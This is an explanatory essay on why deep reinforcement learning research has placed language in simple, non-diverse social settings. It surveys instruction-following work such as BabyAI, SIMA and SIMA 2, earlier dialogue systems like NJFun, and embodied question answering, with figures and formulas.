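# Why deep reinforcement learning has studied language in simple social settings, and what that limits

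## Why learning to act and learning language were studied apart

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. For most of its history, the field had little to do with language. Its best-known successes came in video games, board games and robot control, while a separate field, natural language processing, trained its models on written text. In the second half of the 2010s, more researchers began to combine the two fields, mostly by training agents to move around a simulated room or house and either follow an instruction or answer a question. *SocialAI* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) reviewed that work and found that it used language only in "very simplified and non-diverse social situations".

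An agent in a small simulated room might receive the sentence "go to the red door". The sentence comes at the start, is always true and always meant for the agent, and nobody adds to it. The agent gets a reward when it reaches the door. By contrast, *Social Language Learning* (Steels, 2003) gives the example of a father showing animal pictures to a small child. The father points to a cow, asks what the cow says, and answers the question himself. He does the same with a dog. When he returns to the cow, he repeats the question and waits. The child has to notice that the waiting means something. When the child moos, the father cheers.

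Both the child and the agent learn to connect words with things. The child also has to learn a game, including whose turn it is, what counts as an answer and what the father wants, whereas a programmer settled all of this for the agent in advance. Most research on learning agents has resembled the red door example, in large part because of what each field found easy to do.

### The basic terms

Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, give the standard formulation of reinforcement learning. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent finds itself in a state s and picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r, which is just a number. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means searching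 for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] = E[ Σ γᵏ rₖ₊₁ ], with k = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the red door is worth 1 point and γ is 0.9. An agent that reaches it on the fifth step earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and one that reaches it on the tenth earns about 0.39, so wandering lowers the discounted reward. The E stands for an average over everything that varies between episodes, where an episode is one attempt from start to finish. The door may be in a different place each time, so a good policy has to look for it. If the speaker tells the truth in every episode, a policy gains nothing by checking what the speaker says.

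In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network is the policy or helps compute it, so the agent can work from inputs as large as a screen image. But according to Luketina and colleagues, the agent needs millions or billions of interactions to learn a skill, which often fails on a slightly different task.

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. In doing so, it learns much about meaning. For example, it represents "scorpion" and "spider" similarly because both words appear near "venomous" and "exoskeleton". It can learn this without encountering the things the words describe or talking to anyone.

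Grounding ties words to something outside the text. Luketina and colleagues define it as the correspondence between language and features of the environment, while Kovač and colleagues think it should also include social situations. "Grasp the blue box" refers to an action on an object, whereas "Help your friend to learn his dance lesson" refers to an action on a person, who already knows some of the steps and may not want help. An interaction protocol is the set of rules for who speaks, when, to whom, and what counts as a reply. An agent's social setting consists of the partners it meets and the protocol they follow.

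### Fast simulators on one side, large corpora on the other

Researchers whose method needs millions of attempts tend to choose settings where attempts are quick and easy to run. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced one such setting, the games of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The software gives the agent the screen image as its observation and 18 joystick movements as its actions. The reward is the change in the game's score from one frame to the next, so nobody has to judge how well the agent is playing. The emulator produces up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the pace of the original console.

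In their own benchmark, one training run consisted of 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes each, or up to 417 hours of play in real time. The emulator can produce that many frames in a little over four hours, not counting the time the learning itself takes. They averaged results over 30 such runs for each game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reported that the platform was drawing more and more research, and that a deep reinforcement learning system called Deep Q-Networks had become its most publicised success.

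Bellemare and colleagues drew most of their test games at random from a list of titles that met several criteria, including having a single-player mode. They surely required this for practical reasons, but it meant that any other character in these games, such as the opponent in *Boxing*, is controlled by the game program and does not talk to the player.

Continuous control, where the agent sets the forces on a simulated body's joints, and object manipulation appealed to researchers for the same reason. A simulator stores the position of every limb and object, so it can automatically calculate how far the hand is from the cup. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton describe the period as one of closed problems with "singular, precisely defined rewards". Their list of its achievements runs from backgammon, Go and *StarCraft II* to a Rubik's cube and the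 cooling of data centres. It also includes poker and Stratego, where opponents hide their cards or pieces. Reinforcement learning agents therefore did face opponents with private knowledge, but without conversing with them.

Habit may also have kept the two apart. In *The Second Half* (2025), the AI researcher Shunyu Yao names three ingredients of reinforcement learning: the algorithm, the environment, and the prior knowledge an agent starts with. He writes that researchers long focused mostly on the algorithm. Someone comparing two algorithms wants a fast, familiar environment and has little reason to build one with interesting partners for the agent to interact with.

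This approach is poorly suited to conversation. An Atari agent chooses among 18 actions, but a vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10¹⁵ five-word strings, most of them nonsense. Conversation also has no built-in score, as a game does, to show whether a remark was apt. And the agent needs a partner who answers, which means either a person, who is slow and must be paid, or a program that somebody has to write.

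Researchers in natural language processing could train models on text, which made partners unnecessary. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, describe the field's history as a move to larger and larger collections of text. For decades the field relied on collections such as the Penn Treebank of 1993, a clean sample of English with its grammatical structure marked up. Then researchers turned to text from the web, which needs no marking up. One widely used set of word representations was learned from 1.6 billion words and word pieces in 2013, and another, a year later, from 840 billion. The networks grew as well, from about 10⁸ adjustable parameters to about 10¹¹ by 2020. Text also suits training by prediction, because a model's guess at the next word can be checked against the word that actually follows.

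Bisk and colleagues divide the experience a language learner can draw on into five "world scopes": small corpora, the internet, perception, embodied action and social life. In their view, this history covers only two of these, and most language research of 2020 belonged to the second. That research left out both physical and social experience, but the social omission matters more here. They borrow an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which someone has painted the word "BULL" on a fence around a field. To understand it, a passer-by has to see that a person put it there as a warning and that the animal is on the other side. They argue that training on text does little to make a model represent the people behind the words, and gives it no chance to learn how its own words affect people.

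The second of these complaints has held up better than the first. The first was open to doubt from the start, because predicting what a character in a story will say next often depends on what that character knows. Bisk and colleagues also thought they saw diminishing returns. On one test of word prediction, models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%, and one with 175 billion still missed a quarter of the items. Bigger models then improved much more than those scores suggested. Silver and Sutton, who argue against relying on human text, grant that a single language model now writes poetry, solves physics problems and diagnoses medical complaints. The second complaint holds at any scale, because a model cannot try out a sentence on a fixed corpus and see what happens.

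By 2021, researchers in both fields were describing the gap. Kovač and colleagues saw deep reinforcement learning as focused on navigation and objects, closer to Jean Piaget's child, who explores alone, than to Lev Vygotsky's, who learns through other people. They saw language research as focused on text, without an embodied agent. In language processing, *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (2021) called deep reinforcement learning "still in its infancy" compared with learning from labelled examples.

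### Three early exceptions

Researchers were applying reinforcement learning to conversation well before the Atari work, so the separation was never complete. The best-documented case shows how demanding it is to train a system with human partners.

Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, built NJFun, a telephone service that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. The system needed an activity, a place and a time of day from the caller. Its designers wrote every prompt by hand and fixed the order of topics. The system learned only whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one that named the information wanted, and whether to read back the recognised answer and ask for confirmation. The designers reduced the state of a conversation to seven variables, such as the speech recogniser's confidence and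 the number of times the system had already asked. This gave 62 possible states, 42 of which offered a choice between two actions, so there were 2⁴² possible policies, or over four trillion.

To collect data they had 54 employees of the telephone company AT&T call the system with set tasks while it chose at random between the permitted actions. The result was 311 complete dialogues. From the logs the researchers counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, which gave them a statistical model of how callers react. Then they computed the value Q of every action by working backwards from the end of the call:

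Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action a′ in the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. The system received a reward of +1 at the end of a call if it had all three facts right, and −1 otherwise. The finished policy takes the action with the highest Q. In 124 calls from 21 new callers, it completed 64% of tasks, against 52% for the random version. The difference had a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold for significance, though the difference on a more lenient measure of success was significant. The callers' own ratings did not change.

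Task completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four of each caller's six tasks, but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, a drop small enough to be chance. Singh and colleagues suspected that the learned policy suited experienced callers. If so, the callers did much of the social learning in this experiment by working out how to talk to NJFun.

Singh and colleagues had only 311 dialogues, compared with 5,000 episodes in a single Atari run. They wrote that needing a human in every interaction "severely limited" their data, and this is why they kept the state small. Others at the time proposed simulating the callers instead.

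Seven years later, in *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, Branavan, Chen and colleagues (2009) trained a system without a caller. It read Microsoft's help articles and tried to carry them out, click by click, in a copy of Windows 2000. They noted that interaction was cheaper without a human user. Checking whether the computer problem was fixed was hard, so they used a rougher signal. If no word of the next sentence matched anything on the screen, the system had presumably gone wrong earlier, and it received a reward of −1. Otherwise the reward rose with the share of words it had used and fell with the number of actions it took.

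Trained on this signal alone, the system got 65% of actions right on unseen articles, compared with 76% for a version that had learned from correct action sequences and 29% for a simple rule that left-clicked on whatever the text named first. The figures for getting every action in an article right were 38%, 53% and 10%. Branavan and colleagues had shown that reward could replace most of the human labelling. But the "speaker" was a document, which cannot notice a misunderstanding or rephrase an instruction. In their second test, a puzzle game with written tutorials, a version that never saw the text solved 34% of the puzzles, so part of that task did not need language.

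Steels worked with both a physical robot and a human partner, but used few words. He, Frédéric Kaplan and others taught the names of objects to an AIBO, Sony's robot dog. A person held up an object, said "look", and then said its name, such as "ball". The robot repeated the word as a question, the person confirmed it, and the robot stored a link between the word and that view of the object. Later successes raised the link's score and failures lowered it, which Steels considered reinforcement learning. With three objects, in changing light and against changing backgrounds, the robot gave the right name 80 to 85% of the time over four sessions, counting its early mistakes.

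Kaplan then ran a standard clustering algorithm, which sorts images by similarity without any names, on 164 pictures from the same sessions. It found eight clusters, which seemed to follow the lighting and background more than the objects. Matching one cluster to each name gave 30% correct, and giving every cluster its best-fitting name gave 47%. Steels concluded that a learner cannot find the concepts it needs for communication without the influence of language. The comparison is too weak to show this, because the robot received names and corrections while the algorithm received neither, so the gap mixes the benefit of a partner with the benefit of labels. A passive learner given the same labelled pictures would have been a fairer comparison. Steels's partial reply is that the pictures were good because a person had held the object up and drawn the robot's attention to it.

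In the discussion printed after the chapter, Ken Mogi objected that the robot "is programmed to play the game". Steels agreed. He had scripted the turn-taking, the looking and the asking back, and the robot learned only which word went with which object.

None of these three systems used deep reinforcement learning. NJFun used a small table of states, the Windows system used thousands of hand-designed features, and the AIBO compared new images with stored ones. They are exceptions to the split between reinforcement learning and language, but they don't contradict the narrower claim about deep reinforcement learning. They also show what kept the fields apart, since each team could run its experiment only by simplifying the partner, the language or both. Researchers still prefer rewards that a machine can check. In 2025, according to Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025), training on automatically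 marked puzzles in mathematics and code became a major new stage in building language models.

### Describing a social setting

Words like "simple" and "rich" are too loose to compare such experiments. Five questions do better:

1. How many partners are there?
2. Who may speak, and when?
3. Does the partner respond to what the agent does?
4. Does the partner have beliefs or aims that the agent must infer?
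5. Must the agent discover the protocol, or does it come built in?

| Setting | Partners | Who speaks, and when | Partner responds? | Beliefs or aims to infer? | Protocol to discover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to the red door" | One voice, often with no body | One sentence at the start | No | No | No |
| NJFun | One caller | System asks, caller answers | Yes | Three facts about what the caller wants | No |
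| Windows help articles | None, only a document | The whole text is there from the start | No | Only what the text asks for | No |
| AIBO naming game | One person | Person opens, robot asks back | Yes | Which object the person means | No |
| Father and child | One parent | Parent leads, then waits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last column, the child differs from all the machines. Unlike most later agents, NJFun and the AIBO had live human partners, but their designers had still written the rules of the exchange beforehand.

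The phrase from Kovač and colleagues names two faults that can occur separately. A setting is simple when there is little social structure within one episode, and non-diverse when every episode has the same structure. The red-door task has both faults. Poker is non-diverse because the rules of exchange are the same in every hand, but it is not simple, since a player has to read opponents who bluff. In a world of fifty strangers who each hand over a key after a different greeting, every meeting would be simple, but an agent would need more than one routine.

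Simple settings and unvarying settings limit a learner in different ways. In a simple setting there is nothing social to work out, so no policy gets a higher expected return by working it out. A complex but unvarying setting may contain plenty to work out, but training can build the answer into the network, so the agent never has to find out what kind of exchange it is in. Kovač and colleagues complain that the field had come to treat the naturalness of language as a matter of vocabulary size and variety. A larger vocabulary removes neither limit. Ten thousand differently worded orders to walk to a door, for example, still come from one speaker who never lies, misunderstands or waits for a reply.

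## Agents that follow instructions

In instruction following, an agent receives its goal as a sentence, such as "Go to the red door", and must carry it out. In a 2019 survey of the field, Luketina and colleagues found more studies of tasks like this, where language is part of the problem, than of tasks where text is only an aid.

### From a sentence to an action

An agent that follows instructions has a policy with one more input than the ordinary π(a|s):

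π(a | s, g)

Here g is the goal, given as a sentence. In the same room, the agent should move differently when told "go to the red door" than when told "go to the blue door." Earlier systems first parsed the sentence into a formal language. According to Luketina and colleagues, with deep learning it became common to turn both the sentence and the observation into vectors (lists of numbers) and feed them to the policy.

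Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, built an agent of this kind at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One network turns the current screen image into a vector, and another does the same for the instruction. A mixing module combines the two vectors. An action module, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, then produces a probability for each possible movement and an estimate of the return the agent can expect from that point. Training compares this estimate with the rewards that follow. Actions that lead to a better result than estimated become more probable for similar images and instructions, and those that lead to a worse one become less probable. The agent learns to respond to a word such as "ladder" over many episodes, without being given a definition, because picking up a ladder earns a reward when the instruction contains the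 word and a penalty when it names something else.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation*, give the quantity that training tries to maximise. With g for the instruction, it is:

J = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ | g) ]

This is the usual expected discounted return, except that the reward depends on the instruction as well as the state and action. The expectation is also over instructions, so a good policy has to do well across them.

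The speaker's only role in this formula is to supply g. A program picks a sentence, and the agent earns its reward when the world matches it. If a helpful speaker and a malicious one produced the same sentences equally often in the same rooms, J would be the same for both, and so would the best policy.

With a real person, success would depend on what the speaker wanted. Call that m. The agent would still receive only s and g, but it would have to maximise

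J′ = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ | m) ]

Someone who says "it's cold in here" may want the window shut. To do well on J′, an agent must work out m from the sentence and the circumstances. J and J′ are the same when every sentence states exactly what the speaker wants. Instruction-following tasks usually guarantee this, because the same program writes the sentence and checks whether the agent has fulfilled it.

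### Learning what the words refer to

The problem was hard even when the agent didn't have to work out a speaker's intentions. In Hermann and colleagues' simplest task, the agent stood in a room equally far from two objects and received a single word that described only one of them. The 59 words covered shape, colour, surface pattern, relative size and relative shade. The agent earned 1 point for choosing the right object and lost 1 point for choosing the wrong one. An episode ended when the agent chose an object, or after 300 steps if it hadn't.

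The agent learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes. It received a reward only when it selected an object, so it didn't learn from what it saw on the way there. The researchers added auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions that the network learns to make while it acts. In one, it predicts the next image from the current image and the chosen action. In another, it predicts the words of the instruction from what it currently sees. The other two concern rewards and value estimates. The agent learned fastest with all four. Predicting the instruction from the view can help only because the instruction always describes something in the room. It would be much less useful if the speaker talked about past events or lied.

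The trained agents could handle some phrases they had not seen in training. Hermann and colleagues withheld certain pairs of colour and shape during training, and the agent still picked the right object when tested on them. It did so even when trained only on pairs, never on single words, so it must have learned to separate colour from shape by itself. An agent that learned "larger" and "smaller" on one set of shapes applied them almost perfectly to others. "Lighter" and "darker" carried over to new colours less well, though better than chance. These results average the best five of sixteen training configurations, so they reflect well-tuned agents rather than typical ones.

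Harder tasks needed a curriculum, a series of lessons of increasing difficulty. The agent needed four lessons to learn to fetch an object from a room with a particular floor colour, and it could solve each lesson only after solving the one before. Another agent had to practise in a single room before it could learn instructions such as "pick the red object next to the green object", where swapping the colours changes the meaning.

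### How many lessons a sentence takes

Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) wanted people to be able to teach agents eventually, but a person can't sit through millions of episodes. They built the *BabyAI* platform to measure how far off that goal was. Its world is a flat grid of rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors, and the agent sees only the 7 by 7 block of cells in front of it. A laptop can run more than 3,000 frames a second. The 19 levels range from one where the agent walks to the only object in a room to BossLevel, which requires every skill in the set.

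One BossLevel instruction tells the agent to pick up the grey box behind it, "then go to the grey key and open a door". It follows a fixed grammar. A sentence has one part, or two parts joined by "then" or "after you". Each part is one command, or two joined by "and". Here "then" means that the box must come first, while "and" lets the agent visit the key and open the door in either order. "A door" means that any door will do. A program called the verifier checks the agent's actions against all of this. An agent that completes the instruction in n steps, out of a permitted n_max, receives

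1 − 0.9 · n / n_max

and an agent that doesn't finish gets nothing. If the limit were 500 steps, finishing in 100 would earn 0.82.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues put the number of possible instructions at 2.48 × 10¹⁹, and the grammar shows where that comes from. A description has one of 2 articles, one of 6 colours or none, and one of 4 locations or none, which makes 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions for each kind of object, or 280 for the four kinds. The agent can go to any of them, pick up anything but a door, open a door, or put anything but a door next to something:

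- commands: 280 + 210 + 70 + (210 × 280) = 59,360
- parts: 59,360 + 59,360² ≈ 3.52 × 10⁹
- sentences: about 2 × (3.52 × 10⁹)² ≈ 2.48 × 10¹⁹

The language needs only about thirty different words for this. Some 96% of the sentences are four "put" commands strung together.

Every sentence in the language is given in the same social setting as the red door example. A speaker without a body gives the agent one sentence before its first step and doesn't respond to anything it does. The agent has no beliefs or aims to infer, because the verifier checks its behavior against the sentence itself. The protocol is also built in, because the agent has an input for text and receives only orders through it.

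In the episode that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues illustrate, only a green key will open a locked green door, but the instruction doesn't mention the key. Although a person who fetched it unasked would seem to be filling in what the speaker left out, the agent only has to learn a fact about the door. It can do this by exploring the grid, and it would need the key even if the instruction had no speaker.

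To measure how much teaching a level takes, the researchers counted a level as solved at a 99% success rate. They trained one group of agents by reinforcement learning and the others to imitate a hand-programmed bot that solves every level and stands in for a human teacher. All the agents used one network to encode the sentence and adjust how a second network processed the view. Kovač and colleagues later used this design as a baseline for social tasks. The table gives the original researchers' estimated ranges, in thousands.

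| Level | Task | Demonstrations (thousands) | Reinforcement learning episodes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | Reach the red ball among grey boxes | 8–12 | 16–17 |
| GoToRedBall | Reach the red ball among mixed objects | 50–62 | 261–334 |
| GoToLocal | Reach a named object in one room | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object, which the instruction may describe by location | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
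| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
| GoTo | Reach a named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

In BabyAI, a scripted bot can put one object next to another in about 12 steps. An agent learning by trial and error needed more than two million attempts to do this reliably, and an agent learning from demonstrations needed about 245,000 of them. A person giving one demonstration every ten seconds would take about 680 hours to provide that many. On the harder BossLevel, an agent trained on a million demonstrations succeeded only 77% of the time.

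Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that teaching by real people would need at least a thousandfold improvement. Two years later, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) made three small changes to the network in *BabyAI 1.1*. These raised imitation learning on BossLevel to 90.4% and made reinforcement learning up to three times as efficient, which is useful but far short of a thousandfold improvement.

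The bot could also adapt to the learner. In one experiment the learner began with 1,024 demonstrations, and each new batch came from missions it had just failed. This cut the number of demonstrations needed on the easiest level in the table from between 8,400 and 12,400 to under 1,900, and by a third or more on the next two. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues found savings of about the same size without the adaptation when they took the demonstrations from an agent already trained by reinforcement learning. They suggest that this agent's behaviour was easier to copy because it had the same network design as the learner. In either case the learner couldn't ask for an example or show that it was confused.

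### Instructions in people's own words

A fixed grammar also leaves out the different ways people word the same request, such as "Get me a drink" and "Can you take the beverage to me?", an example from Pang and colleagues. A policy trained on such sentences has to learn that they are equivalent while it is still learning to move, which slows its learning.

In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained agents only on templated language, sentences made by filling slots in a fixed pattern. They passed every sentence through BERT, a language model pretrained on text, which gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. An agent that has learned to respond to "put a train on the bed" may therefore also respond correctly to "put a locomotive on the bunk". The researchers kept BERT's weights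 fixed because training them on the templates would have overfitted the model to those few sentences.

The agents worked in a simulated 3D room with models of everyday objects. In the finding task, they had to lift one of two objects in response to "Find a X". In the putting task, they had to place one of three objects on a bed or a tray. Hill and colleagues then tested the agents on instructions typed by people recruited online. For the putting task, the typed instructions contained many typing errors and 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates. For comparison, five other people tried to carry out the same sort of instructions. The table shows the percentage of episodes that the agents and these five people completed.

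| | Finding, human wording | Putting, both nouns replaced by synonyms | Putting, human wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50 | 17 | 17 |
| Whole words, no pretraining | 61 | 3 | 36 |
| Word fragments and typing errors in training, no pretraining | 69 | 13 | 56 |
| BERT, word vectors averaged | 76 | 57 | 49 |
| BERT, extra trained layer and typing errors in training | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| People | 75 | not tested | 69 |

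The best agents did as well as the people. BERT's knowledge of meaning explains only part of this, because much of the difficulty with human wording in this test came from typing errors. BERT made nearly all the difference on synonyms, where agents scored 70% with it and 13% without it. But on the putting instructions that people typed, an agent with no pretraining improved from 36% to 56% by reading words in fragments and practising on misspelt templates, which was better than the plain BERT agent.

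The human testers themselves scored only 69%. Hill and colleagues trace some of their failures to instructions like "Put a toy on the bed" in a room where any of the objects could have been a toy. The person who wrote such an instruction had seen a room with only one movable object, so "a toy" was clear to them, but the tester saw three. In ordinary conversation, the listener would ask which toy the speaker meant. Although the instructions now came from people, each exchange was still limited to one sentence, because the writers had finished before the test began and neither the agents nor the human testers could ask them anything.

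### Why researchers kept the setting simple

According to Luketina and colleagues, most studies used synthetic language "to easily acquire data and constrain the difficulty of problems considered". Some researchers used instructions written by people, but this had not become standard because reinforcement learning needs too many trials. A program can write two million instructions for free. Hill and colleagues describe the same problem in their own field, and they used human sentences only for the test, where a thousand episodes were enough.

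A controlled language lets researchers measure things they otherwise couldn't, which is a better argument for it than cost. Hermann and colleagues could show that their agent combined familiar words in new ways only because they knew every phrase it had received and had withheld some on purpose. The BabyAI figures depend on a 99% threshold, which makes sense only if every instruction is clear and achievable. In the putting task, people following human-written instructions succeeded 69% of the time, so an agent's failure could be the fault of the agent or of the person who wrote the instruction. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues say they chose a synthetic language partly to have full control over what each instruction meant. If an agent needs 245,000 demonstrations to learn "put the ball next to the box" under these conditions, adding sarcasm or a second speaker would not have helped researchers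 explain why.

I think the argument is sound for words and objects. Luketina and colleagues had doubts even about these, because real language has a few very common words and a great many rare ones, while these tasks use a handful of words that each recur often, with plenty of evidence for what they refer to. They expected agents trained on such language to generalise poorly outside their closed worlds. The argument gives no support for social abilities, because an experiment can't measure the effect of something it holds constant. Researchers can use BabyAI to measure how many episodes an agent needs to learn "next to", but not how many it would need to learn that a speaker is mistaken, because no speaker in BabyAI is ever mistaken.

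### From instructions to conversation

Later work at Google DeepMind made the environments, tasks and language more varied but left the social setting as simple as before. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA, an agent that acts in research environments and in commercial video games such as *No Man's Sky* and *Goat Simulator 3*. It receives the screen image and an instruction in open-ended English, and it controls a keyboard and mouse. The tests covered 1,485 tasks in seven environments, from "jump" to "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay".

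Reinforcement learning often requires running hundreds or thousands of copies of a game at once. The SIMA team couldn't do this because each copy of a commercial game needs its own graphics processor, so they used behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to imitate the actions in recordings of human play. SIMA therefore isn't a case of reinforcement learning, although its task has the same form, π(a | s, g).

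Some of the recordings came from pairs of people. One person, the setter, told the other, the solver, what to do while both watched the same view of the game. The setter could respond to whatever the solver did. SIMA learned only the solver's actions and had no way to produce language. The team also concentrated on single-player games and on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out.

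On a set of tasks from *No Man's Sky*, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for a version that received no instructions. The human score was low partly because the judges failed anyone who did something irrelevant first. Averaged over the seven environments, SIMA, which was trained on many games, did 67% better than agents trained on one environment each.

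Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025), in *SIMA 2*, rebuilt the agent around Gemini, Google's language model, and this time they did use reinforcement learning. Training had three ingredients:

- **Human play.** Most of the data again came from recordings of people, which the team cut into short stretches with one instruction each.
- **"Bridge" data.** Human play contains no running commentary, so a larger Gemini model went through a small number of good recordings and wrote reasoning and dialogue to match the actions.
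- **Reinforcement learning.** The agent then practised tasks that a program could check, and received rewards for completing them or for answering questions about the scene correctly.

SIMA 2 had a success rate of 65%, compared with 31% for the original SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act inside virtual worlds* (2025). Google DeepMind's announcement of SIMA 2 (2025) says these tests cover games the agent had trained on and are much harder than the ones SIMA faced in 2024. In two games it had never played, a Viking survival game called *ASKA* and a research version of *Minecraft*, SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points. It succeeded at least once on 26 of 50 kinds of *Minecraft* task. People new to these games also found them hard, succeeding at the first attempt on about 32% of a sample of *ASKA*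 tasks and 19% of a sample of *Minecraft* tasks.

A language model's knowledge alone did not produce these results. Without training on gameplay, the same small Gemini model completed 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments, and the larger one completed 7.0%. Both models were from 2025, and the tasks demanded quick, precise control.

SIMA 2 can talk as well as act. When asked to check what some egg-shaped objects were made of, it agreed, walked over to one, read the text on the screen and reported that they were plants containing carbon. Other researchers had studied such requests as a separate task called embodied question answering. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 reasoned that this meant the red one. According to Bolton and colleagues, it can also ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, which the agents and testers in the toy example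 could not do.

That is a real change in the protocol, since the agent can now speak and the user can answer, but the evidence for it consists of examples. The success rates measure whether the agent carried out a task, not whether it asked a sensible question or noticed that the user was confused. The rewards likewise covered completed tasks and correct answers, with some extra reward on certain tasks for following instructions closely. The agent's conversational ability must come mostly from Gemini's original training and from the bridge data, in which a model wrote lines after the game was over, when nobody could reply.

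In one experiment, the team removed the human speaker. One Gemini model set tasks for SIMA 2 in *ASKA*, another scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on its own scored experience. On a fixed list of tasks, it passed fewer than a quarter at first and all of them by the end. The same model supplied the training scores and the final marks, so some of that gain could come from learning what that model scores highly rather than from playing better. This is less of a concern because, in a separate test where people guided agents through the game by hand, the self-trained one got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The agent could therefore learn to play *ASKA* from suitable instructions written by a program instead of a person.

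Google DeepMind calls SIMA 2 a "companion". The experiments Bolton and colleagues describe still involve one user and one helper, and the user nearly always decides what they do. The agent doesn't have to choose between two people who want different things or judge whether the user is telling the truth.

The clearest exception is a game of 21 questions, which SIMA 2 played together with the larger Gemini model. The user thought of an object in the game world, and the agent had to identify it by exploring and asking questions. The user knew something that the agent didn't, and the agent led the conversation. Bolton and colleagues present the game as a single demonstration and give no success rate. Gemini could also have learned the game's familiar rules from text, and those rules require the user to answer honestly.

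## Agents that explore to answer a question

In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a building, receives a question such as "What color is the car?", and has to move around until it can answer. The task seems a step closer to conversation than following instructions, because the agent has to reply as well as act. Since 2017 researchers have made the buildings, questions and answers much more varied, but they have changed the exchange between asker and agent far less.

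### Questions about a house

*Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) introduced the task. It used homes from House3D, a simulator based on more than 45,000 interiors that people designed with an online tool. The researchers kept just over 750 realistic homes, with about eight rooms each. The agent sees through a single camera and has no map.

A program wrote the questions from templates. Das and colleagues designed nine templates, including some for counting and for comparing distances, but used only four in their experiments:

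- What room is the [object] located in?
- What color is the [object]?
- What color is the [object] in the [room]?
- What is [on, above, below or next to] the [object] in the [room]?

Each of these questions is about one object, so the shortest path to that object can serve as a demonstration. The program also dropped any question about an object that appeared more than once in the house. A house with two air conditioners, for example, produced no question about "the air conditioner", so the agent never faced the kind of ambiguity that later confused Hill and colleagues' human testers.

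The agent navigates with a planner and a controller. The planner chooses to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The controller then looks at each new view and decides whether to repeat that action, up to five times, before the planner chooses again. The planner therefore makes fewer decisions on a long walk, which makes it easier to learn which ones mattered. When the walk ends, an answering module weights the last five images by their relevance to the question and gives a probability to each of 172 possible answers, all of them colours, rooms or objects.

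Das and colleagues first trained the navigator to copy shortest paths. It began 10 steps from the object, and they moved the start back another 10 steps with each pass through the data. They trained the answering module separately, on images from the same paths. The two parts worked badly together because a navigator that strayed from the path supplied views unlike those in the answering module's training. So they froze the answering module and trained the navigator further by reinforcement learning. The navigator received a reward of 5 if it chose to stop and the answer was right, plus 0.005 times any distance it gained by moving forward.

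This second stage made little difference to the answers. Das and colleagues measured the average rank the agent gave the right answer among all 172, where 1 is best. When the agent started 30 actions from the object, the average improved from 3.13 to 2.99, but from 10 actions away it worsened from 3.09 to 3.13. A simpler navigator that never received the question scored 3.07 from 30 actions away. Even with images from the shortest path, the answering module scored only 3.21. Das and colleagues inferred that the shortest path does not end at the best viewpoint. Another possible explanation is that the answers depended little on what the agent saw.

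### One episode in order

Every episode has the same form:

q → a₁, a₂, …, a_T → y

The program supplies the question q. The agent then takes up to 100 actions, each a movement or "stop". Finally, the answering module picks the answer y from the list of 172, and the episode ends.

This setting is nearly as simple as the red door task when judged by the five questions used earlier to describe social settings. The agent has one partner, which has no body. The partner speaks once at the start, the agent speaks once at the end, and nobody responds to the answer. The partner has no beliefs or aims for the agent to infer, because it is a program that already has the colour of the car on file. The designers also built in the protocol.

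The agent cannot speak before it moves, because its actions during the walk include no words, and it cannot look again after answering, because it has no actions left. A person might ask "Do you mean the one in the garage?" before setting off, or give a first guess and then go and check. Training could not teach the agent to do either. In 2021, Kovač and colleagues criticised this fixed order of moving and speaking.

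The agent has some control over when it answers, because it can stop early. After reinforcement learning, it stopped by itself in only 24 to 32% of episodes, depending on the starting distance, according to the final version of *Embodied Question Answering* (2018). In the rest, it answered when it reached the 100-action limit.

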